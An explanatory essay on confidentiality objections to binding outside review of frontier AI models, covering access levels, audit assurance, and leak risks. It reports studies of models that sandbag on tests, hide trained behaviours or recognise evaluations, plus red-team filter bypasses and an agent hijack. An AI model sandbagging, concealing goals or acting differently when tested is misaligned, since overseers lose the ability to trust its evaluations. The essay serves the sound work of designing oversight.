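# Confidentiality and security objections to binding outside review of frontier AI models

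## What binding outside review is and why secrecy is raised against it

In binding outside review, a body independent of an AI developer examines the developer's decisions about a model, and the developer must follow the result. The reviewer may be a private firm, a nonprofit or a government office, and it can approve, delay, veto or attach conditions to a decision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that train and control them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

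One objection to binding outside review is that reviewers would need access to material that developers guard closely, and each outsider with access creates another route for leaks and theft.

### What developers decide, and what a reviewer's verdict counts for

Large developers make their main safety decisions under their own document, usually called a frontier safety framework. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, the usual procedure has two stages. An internal team tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or deploy the model.

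Deployment can mean releasing a model to customers or using it inside the company, often long before release. Internal use carries its own dangers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives the example of a model with unintended goals that tries to poison its successor. A reviewer might therefore examine the decisions to train a model further, to use it internally and to release it. A review that begins shortly before release comes too late for the first two.

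Most outside review today is advisory. The reviewer tests the model or reads the developer's evidence and reports what it found, and the developer decides what to do. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's own tests, probing the same safety claims by different methods, and lending expertise that the company lacks. The Forum sees this work as a complement to internal processes, not a replacement for them. Anthropic took a similar position when it engaged the consulting firm Accenture, stating in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The evaluator Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that review from inside a company may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

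Binding review is stronger than compulsory review because the developer cannot go ahead against the reviewer's finding. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to submit their models to independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026. A developer with a duty to undergo an audit cannot refuse one, but the auditor has no veto unless the law adds one.

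At the end of 2026, outside review of frontier models depends mostly on developers' promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also pays Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced a pilot with Apollo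 Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised the choice of assessors. Developers can also refuse review, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The EU's code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), they must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot secure an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

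### What developers protect, and how much of it a reviewer can see

The secrecy objections concern three kinds of material. One is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so a thief with the weights of an unreleased model could use it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. A rival could learn a good deal about how to build a similar model from a record of how much computing power went into each stage of a training run.

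Hazardous evaluation details are test questions, results or methods that could help someone cause serious harm or defeat a model's safeguards. Suppose a reviewer finds a style of prompt that reliably gets past the filter meant to block questions about pathogens. The review is meant to find such weaknesses, but an attacker could use the same finding to get past the filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reviewers who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters will learn where those filters fail.

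The loss of a trade secret mainly harms the company and its investors, while stolen weights or a working bypass can hurt people unconnected to the company. Commercial and safety information are not always easy to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026) that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

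How much of this a reviewer sees depends partly on how deeply they can access the model. Access is usually divided into three levels, which the table sets out following Charnock and colleagues. In the table, activations are the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, gradients show how its output would shift if the weights changed, and log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text.

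| Access | What the reviewer can do | Value for the review | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, but with limited confidence | Observed behaviour, including any bypass the reviewer discovers |
| Grey-box | See or adjust some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations | Draws out hidden capabilities better | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
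| White-box | See all internals, including activations and gradients, and change them | Probably the most accurate picture of risk | Tampering, reverse engineering and weight theft, unless safeguards prevent them |

Authors define the access tiers slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, places it in the grey-box tier. A rule that grants "grey-box access" without listing the permitted operations would let each side interpret it as it likes.

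Outside review also depends on information about the model (training data, internal test results, details of safeguards) and on time, both of which Charnock and colleagues distinguish from model access. A reviewer limited to black-box testing might still read every internal safety memo. Deep access may be of little use if the reviewer has only a few days. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

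The distinction between custody and use also matters in this debate. A reviewer has custody of weights or documents if it holds a copy, and use of them if it works with them on systems that the developer controls. Structured access, an interface that permits chosen tests and withholds the weights, lets a reviewer run some grey-box and even white-box analyses without holding the model's parameters. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a US government agency, recommended such interfaces to reduce the danger to trade secrets and misuse controls. An intruder who breaks into a reviewer's network gets whatever the reviewer has in custody, while one who steals a reviewer's login gets what the interface allows until the developer closes the account.

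### The argument from secrecy

Put as strongly as possible, the objection has four premises:

1. A reviewer who has to decide must see protected material.
2. Each added viewer raises the chance of a leak.
3. Nobody can undo a leak of weights or hazardous details.
4. The available safeguards do not lower the risk enough.

Opponents conclude that binding review would risk lasting harm to the public as well as the developer, and that governments should not impose it.

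People who favour review provide some of the best support for the claim that reviewers must see protected material. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access and comprehensive information for several situations, including when deployment decisions depend on the evaluation's results, as they do in every binding review of a release. If the advocates are right that shallow testing misses dangerous capabilities, a reviewer with a veto but only shallow access will sometimes approve models it should have stopped.

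The claim that adding viewers raises the risk of a leak does not assume that reviewers are dishonest. Hurel and colleagues include accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the review among the risks they map. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The claim does not establish the size of the increase, which may be large or trivial compared with the risk from the developer's own staff and suppliers.

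The claim that a leak cannot be undone is the hardest part of the argument to dispute, at least for weights. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a copied file. Leaks of hazardous details vary more in whether they can be remedied. If a way to bypass a model's filters leaks, the developer may be able to repair the filters, and the bypass then loses most of its value. There is no similar repair for a leaked method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

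Objectors can also cite supporters of outside review on the limits of current safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that secure enclaves (hardware-isolated parts of a computer designed to hide their contents from the operator) must probably become more efficient and less burdensome before reviewers can rely on them at scale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose four levels of assurance but accept that the upper two are not yet feasible. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can yet carry out assessments that are both rigorous and secure.

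Even if all four premises are true, they show only that binding review has a downside. The objection succeeds only if that downside outweighs the harm that review would prevent, such as the release of a model that its developer wrongly thought safe. An objector can reply that a stolen model in hostile hands has no safeguards, so a leak could cause the same disaster that review was meant to prevent. This reply is strong where the reviewer holds the model's weights, but much weaker where the reviewer only runs tests on the developer's machines, since the "must see" in the first premise does not require the reviewer to hold anything.

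### What binding power adds

Much of this argument would also apply to an advisory reviewer with deep access. Binding power changes the argument in several ways, most of which strengthen it.

A developer under voluntary review can turn away a reviewer whose security looks weak, withhold a particular document, and choose who reviews it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, which outside experts regard as a threat to independence. Choosing reviewers is also a security control, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as one when it says that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Under a binding scheme, someone else would have to decide whether a reviewer meets that standard, and the developer would have to accept the decision.

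The reviewer would also become a more attractive target for theft. A body that rules on every large developer's models could gather protected material from all of them, so one successful intrusion would yield what a thief now has to steal from each company separately. Advance word of its decisions, such as one to block a flagship release, would be worth money to rivals and stock traders and would interest foreign intelligence services.

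Binding review also requires keeping records, which can be stolen. An adviser can delete its notes after giving its opinion, but a body that stops a company from releasing a product should expect a challenge, perhaps in court, and must be able to show what it relied on. It therefore has to keep the evidence, or at least a reliable way to retrieve it.

Binding power would, however, make a reviewer less dependent on disclosing sensitive findings to have influence. An adviser's influence comes mainly from publicity, so it has reason to put as much as it can into its public report. A reviewer with a veto can stop a release without publishing the technical details, although the public would still want reasons.

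### Who presses the objection and who answers it

Developers raise the secrecy objection in a milder form than the four premises. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It gives this as a reason to bring in evaluators, who can see the evidence and report their conclusions. Developers bargained harder in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The talks covered proposals to have employees watch the evaluators and to bar evaluators from serving two developers at once.

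Both companies qualified that account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose that the cuts were large. OpenAI's published principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such an arrangement can protect secrets, but it can also soften bad news, and a reader who sees only the edited report can't easily tell which happened.

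The trade body holds that assessors should get the minimum information necessary, and that training data and model weights need protection. Hurel and colleagues describe the worry more strongly, as a fear of leaked intellectual property and of exploitation by state-sponsored thieves, which they say leads developers to restrict access. Their study, which Google supported, drew on workshops that included staff of frontier developers. It did not cover government regulators, so its findings bear only indirectly on a state reviewer with a veto.

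None of these statements is an argument that secrecy rules out compulsory review, and both leading developers have endorsed some version of it. OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. A duty to undergo tests gives a reviewer much less power than a veto would, and a developer could accept testing but oppose a veto on security grounds.

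Advocates of auditing draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Brundage and colleagues grant that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but argue that because the public cannot see them, independent experts must do so on its behalf. They note that companies already show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. These examples show that outsiders can routinely work with secrets. The comparison is weaker on the scale of harm, since leaked financial accounts damage one firm and its shareholders, whereas leaked weights could put a dangerous model in anyone's hands.

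Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk. They base this on practice in other industries and offer no measured rate of leaks from AI evaluations. Hurel and colleagues stress that when developers restrict access out of fear, evaluators lack the information they need to do their job. In the summary of their study, they recommend that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety.

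Both developers and advocates of auditing have something to gain from their positions. Secrecy protects developers from scrutiny as well as theft, and several signatories to the case for auditing are employed by METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate frontier models.

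## Deciding what a reviewer must see

The secrecy objection rests on the premise that a reviewer must see protected material to reach a decision. How much material depends on the decision. A designer can break the decision into questions of fact, identify the evidence that would answer each one, and grant the least access that provides that evidence. If the designer starts instead from everything a reviewer might find useful, the scheme will require access to nearly everything the developer has.

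Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the set of information a developer wants to keep private with the set an evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists only where the two sets overlap. The developer can keep the rest of its private information secret without affecting the review. They count know-how and access to the model itself as information, as well as facts. The same problem can arise for evaluators, who have secrets of their own, such as unpublished test questions.

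Apollo Research proposes keeping R small in practice by having evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims that the developer has made. Evaluators can identify the relevant evidence much more easily when testing a claim that certain filters block help with pathogens than when told to "assess the model". In a binding scheme, though, the developer should not be the only one to choose the claims, since it could leave out any it cannot support.

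### The case for going beyond black-box tests

The argument that reviewers need more than prompts and outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models were almost entirely black-box, meaning that auditors could only send prompts and see outputs. The paper points out that testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts they think of. They can miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. They also can't tell from outputs alone whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Most importantly, a black-box test can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it can't prove that none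 exists.

A reviewer with access to a model's internals can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, interfere with its activations directly, or fine-tune it to recover abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in conversations, while a tester with access to internals can check whether the model's activations represent the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be tailoring its answers to those politics.

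"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a model. This information helps a reviewer trace a problem to its cause and avoid repeating the developer's tests.

For the secrecy objection, the most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper is a table that matches testing techniques to types of access. One type is "de facto white-box" access, in which the reviewer can run any operation on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. In principle, this access allows every model test in the table, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once, so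 whether reviewers can run all these tests through one in practice depends on engineering.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than stronger access. They leave open when an auditor needs more than that.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

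Charnock and colleagues turned the general argument into three Access Levels (ALs), each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, filter responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the reviewer specifies, direct access to the filters |
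| Information | Topics excluded from training, risky topics included, system prompt, list and design of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
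| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results |

The levels help settle the disagreement over where fine-tuning belongs. AL2 allows ordinary fine-tuning, and only redefining what the training rewards requires AL3.

The paper words its advice on when to use AL3 in two ways, and the difference matters for binding review. The summary lists step changes in capability and decisions that depend on the evaluation as separate reasons to use AL3, so every binding review of a release would call for white-box access. In the body of the paper, both conditions must hold, which would exempt a minor update from white-box access even where the reviewer has a veto. The narrower reading fits better with the paper's advice that AL1 may suit minor updates.

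Charnock and colleagues matched the three levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which they read as requiring at least AL1. They thought frontier companies could clearly provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

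A developer can substitute one kind of access for another only to a limited extent. Log-probabilities let a reviewer reach a reliable result with fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short review. But a reviewer with the entire training dataset and only black-box access to the model would still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

The similarly named AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues measure how much others can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They cover the company as well as the model, and a higher level means the auditor could detect more deception.

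| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Would miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access and a few documents, for weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets |
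| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything, over several years | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware, logs and premises by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

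Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 around $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year.

A binding reviewer working at AAL-2 therefore has to assume that the developer is not actively deceiving it. This assumption is riskier than in a voluntary audit, because a company has more reason to hide a problem from a reviewer who can block its product. More access would not fix this immediately, because the methods and institutions that AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on do not exist yet. A law that required the top level of assurance today would expose a great deal of protected material without providing that assurance.

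### Whether deeper access changes the findings

In 2025, two developers and two government institutes described joint testing that went well beyond what a customer can do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse that May. The institute received prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testing led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of its filters. OpenAI says the access exposed some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users, who lack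 that access, to reach.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The testers could also read the design of the safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, and see the filters' scores as they worked. They found one bypass so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that deeper access had made more sophisticated discoveries possible. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also reports that the work required in-depth access,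 including details of the safeguards and tools that the companies do not make public.

These accounts come from the participants, and nobody ran a second team with less access for comparison. CAISI made one of the most serious findings with less access. Its early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the design, but it attacked the released product. CAISI combined two new security flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

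Neither company lists the main model's weights, activations or gradients among the things it shared. Most of what the testers found valuable (unprotected versions, filter scores, safeguard documents) belongs to AL1 or AL2. The joint tests are therefore good evidence for giving reviewers more than the public product, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers need access to the model's internals.

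Controlled experiments come closer to answering that question. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team try to identify those. Without permission to train the models, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and readings of activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. The activation readings were more informative than outputs alone, but also produced false alarms. When the investigators could fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

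Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at detecting that a model was hiding them. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that had been holding back, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement was not reliable evidence of concealment. A reviewer deciding on a release mostly needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding the ability. The result may overstate how well the method works, since Taylor and colleagues built in the underperformance artificially and warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform could be harder to unlock.

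In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from access to internals. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each version with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with the three best tools, all black-box. These tools use a second model to write many varied prompts, and they permit things that ordinary chat does not, such as dictating the opening words of the model's reply. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but elsewhere they often made no difference or lowered it. Part of the trouble was that the agent sometimes got the right evidence from a tool and failed to use it, so a human specialist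 might do better.

What a reviewer must see seems to depend largely on whether the model is candid. Zhong and colleagues' *Pando* (2026) controlled whether a model explained its decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were honest, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based methods helped, but most other white-box methods still failed.

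A model's activations may also reveal information that its behaviour does not. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined whether 11 open models can tell a test from ordinary use. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations generally distinguished the two better than the models' behaviour did. In one small model, the internal signal scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's answers were barely better than chance. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a reviewer who sees only its behaviour may be misled. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, likewise found that some tests that alter a model's internals help predict how well it will withstand prompt-based attacks.

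The experiments on hidden abilities and behaviours used models that researchers had altered for the purpose, and the alteration can distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined the *Pando* models and found that training had made them worse at general conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. In another collection, of 19 models, a common technique for reading activations worked better the more closely the altered model matched its original in general ability. Damaged test models can therefore make white-box tools look weaker than they would be on a real product. Some training methods instead make the tools look stronger, because they leave traces in the activations that make the hidden behaviour too easy to detect.

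The case for giving reviewers fine-tuning access and unprotected versions of the model is therefore stronger at present than the case for letting them read activations. A designer who had to ration access should grant those two first, and reserve activations and gradients for cases where there is reason to doubt the model's outputs.

### Questions that testing the model cannot answer

Some of the questions behind a release decision have little to do with the model. Apollo Research gives the examples of whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere its models run and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Access to the weights would not reveal either. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators to assess serious incidents and the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices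 as well as the systems. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommends in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that assessments cover at least how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, which is the only one of the three that is mainly about the model.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the possible evidence into four kinds:

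- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of controls
- operational, such as incident records and staff interviews
- technical, such as logs, code and model evaluations

Gomez and colleagues find that audits of governance cost less than audits of models and stay valid longer, because committees and release rules change more slowly than models do. They were writing about auditors who report to the company's own board. An outside reviewer would ask many of the same questions, but the company has less reason to trust an outsider with the answers.

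### When evidence is missing

A reviewer will not always get the evidence it asks for, because the developer may refuse, the necessary tool may not exist, or time may run out. Whether the missing evidence hurts the developer or the reviewer depends on the default rule. If a release needs the reviewer's approval, the developer is worse off, because the reviewer can decline to approve. If a release goes ahead unless the reviewer vetoes it, the reviewer has to justify a veto without the evidence.

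The default affects what a developer will disclose. A developer that needs approval can decide whether the release is worth disclosing each secret, while one facing only a possible veto gains by withholding unless the law penalises refusal. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. They base this on existing standards for financial auditors and pair it with fair arbitration of disputes. In a veto scheme, an adverse inference shifts the burden of proof back to the developer on the point it refused to document.

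The default also affects how deep a reviewer's access must go. A veto can rest on a single demonstrated failure, which black-box tests are good at producing. Approval requires grounds for believing that no serious failure remains, and black-box tests alone cannot provide them. An approval scheme will therefore tend to require more protected material than a veto scheme for the same model. It also gives the developer a stronger reason to provide that material.

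Reviewers can also abuse approval schemes. A reviewer that loses nothing from delay has little reason to limit its requests. Requiring it to state which question each request serves would help, as would giving the developer a quick way to object. Casper and colleagues suggest a process of this kind for disputes over particular requests. If the law treats a release as approved once a fixed period has passed, the reviewer must veto the release before the deadline to stop it, and a developer could get approval by stalling. Starting the period only when the reviewer has the access it is entitled to would remove that incentive.

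### An example: a model that may help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer needs a reviewer's approval to release a model to the public. The developer's own tests suggest that the model might substantially help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The developer has added safeguards and considers the remaining risk low. The reviewer's decision depends on the answers to five questions.

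| Question | Least access that could answer it | Type of evidence | Custody of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model give substantial help when nothing restrains it? | Prompts and outputs from a version without refusal training, with filters off | Model behaviour | No |
| Could the tests have understated its ability? | Fine-tuning through an interface run by the developer, plus activations if doubts remain | Internals | No |
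| Would the safeguards stop a determined user? | The version planned for release, versions with single protections off, filter scores, safeguard design and content policy | Model behaviour and documents | No |
| Did the developer test properly, and on the model it will release? | Full test reports, a sample of transcripts and logs, outputs from both versions for comparison | Documents and model behaviour | No |
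| Would the developer notice misuse after release and act on it? | Monitoring plans, incident records, release checklists, interviews with the staff responsible | Documents and interviews | No |

The reviewer needs access to the model's internals only to check whether its ability has been understated, and that check may be unnecessary. If the unrestrained model plainly gives substantial help, the danger is established, and the reviewer can go straight to the safeguards. Hidden ability matters when the model appears harmless and the developer relies on that. A developer that concedes the danger and relies on safeguards can therefore keep more of the model's internals private than one that claims the model is incapable of giving such help.

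By the same logic, if the developer will not permit fine-tuning, the reviewer can assume that the model is capable and judge the release on its safeguards. The developer can then keep its secret without having the whole application rejected for the refusal.

The reviewer's own tests will produce dangerous answers and perhaps new ways to bypass the model's safeguards, so redacting the developer's documents would not keep hazardous details out of this review.

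Documents alone are also a weak basis for judging how the developer would respond to misuse. Interviews can show whether staff actually follow a checklist when a release date is close.

The table omits much of what developers guard most closely. The reviewer may want to know whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, but a list of excluded topics would answer that without revealing how the developer assembled the rest. Answering the five questions also doesn't require a record of how much computing power went into each stage of training. Such records become relevant when a reviewer has to rule out undisclosed training runs, which is a different decision.

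The access in the table is roughly AAL-2, which is enough to catch careless testing, but a reviewer might still miss forged logs or a model swapped after the review. A reviewer with custody of its own copy of the model would know exactly what it had tested, but would still have to check that the developer released the same model. A better reason for custody is to keep the reviewer's questions secret. A developer that hosts the tests might see the questions and train its next model to pass them, so a reviewer without a copy needs an interface that hides its questions from the developer.

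## Estimating the added risk of leaks and theft

A reviewer that never holds a copy of a model can still lose a password, mislay a test report or employ someone who sells what they learn. The secrecy objection rests on the assumption that every added viewer raises the chance of a leak, but that assumption leaves the size of the increase unknown. The objection is stronger against a scheme that nearly doubles a developer's chance of losing its weights than against one that raises that chance by a fiftieth.

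There is no measured leak rate for AI reviewers, so the designer of a review scheme has to estimate the risk from expert judgement and from incidents that mostly involved people other than reviewers. The designer then has to compare that estimate with the exposure developers already accept.

### How the RUSI taskforce rates the risks

The most detailed expert judgement comes from Hurel and colleagues, who held three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, with support from Google. They sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories:

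- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards with crafted prompts, or with instructions hidden in material the model reads.
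- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out through human or technical error.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals a reviewer's login.
- **Access persistence:** a reviewer's access stays open after the review, and someone exploits it.

The study treats harmful use of the model, such as automated hacking, as a possible result of these failures. It then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A dash in the table below means the study gives no rating.

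| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
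| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

"High" means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings describe how useful the access would be to someone who is already attacking, not how often attacks happen or how much damage would follow, so a designer cannot turn them into probabilities.

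Only one kind of access, reading a model's internals, has a high rating for theft. That row combines reading activations with reading the weights, and the main reason given for the rating is that the weights could be copied directly. Reading activations through an interface that withholds the weights would presumably deserve a lower rating. The high rating mostly reflects the risk of giving reviewers custody of the weights, which none of the questions in the biological weapons example required.

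The study ranks evaluation data, along with queries, as the type of access with the lowest overall risk, but it rates the risk of accidental exposure as high. For a review of biological risk, that rating may matter more than the other ratings for evaluation data, because the data could include working bypasses of the model's safeguards and the dangerous answers they produced.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that "some of the threats are hypothetical" and call their ratings indicative. Most of their real-world examples come from outside safety evaluation. Their example of access persistence, for instance, is a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models that a contractor had left open to anyone. They describe this as a misconfiguration and cite no evidence of misuse. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* likewise describes separating existing threats from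 potential ones as a major challenge for the taskforce. The matrix works well as a checklist of what to guard against, but estimating likelihood requires evidence from actual failures.

### What query access alone can reveal

A reviewer who can only send prompts can still learn more about a model than its answers state. Researchers cited by Hurel and colleagues recovered pieces of training data by prompting GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and later did the same with commercial models. Others worked out part of a commercial model's internals through its ordinary interface, or identified the model behind a service from the pattern of its replies.

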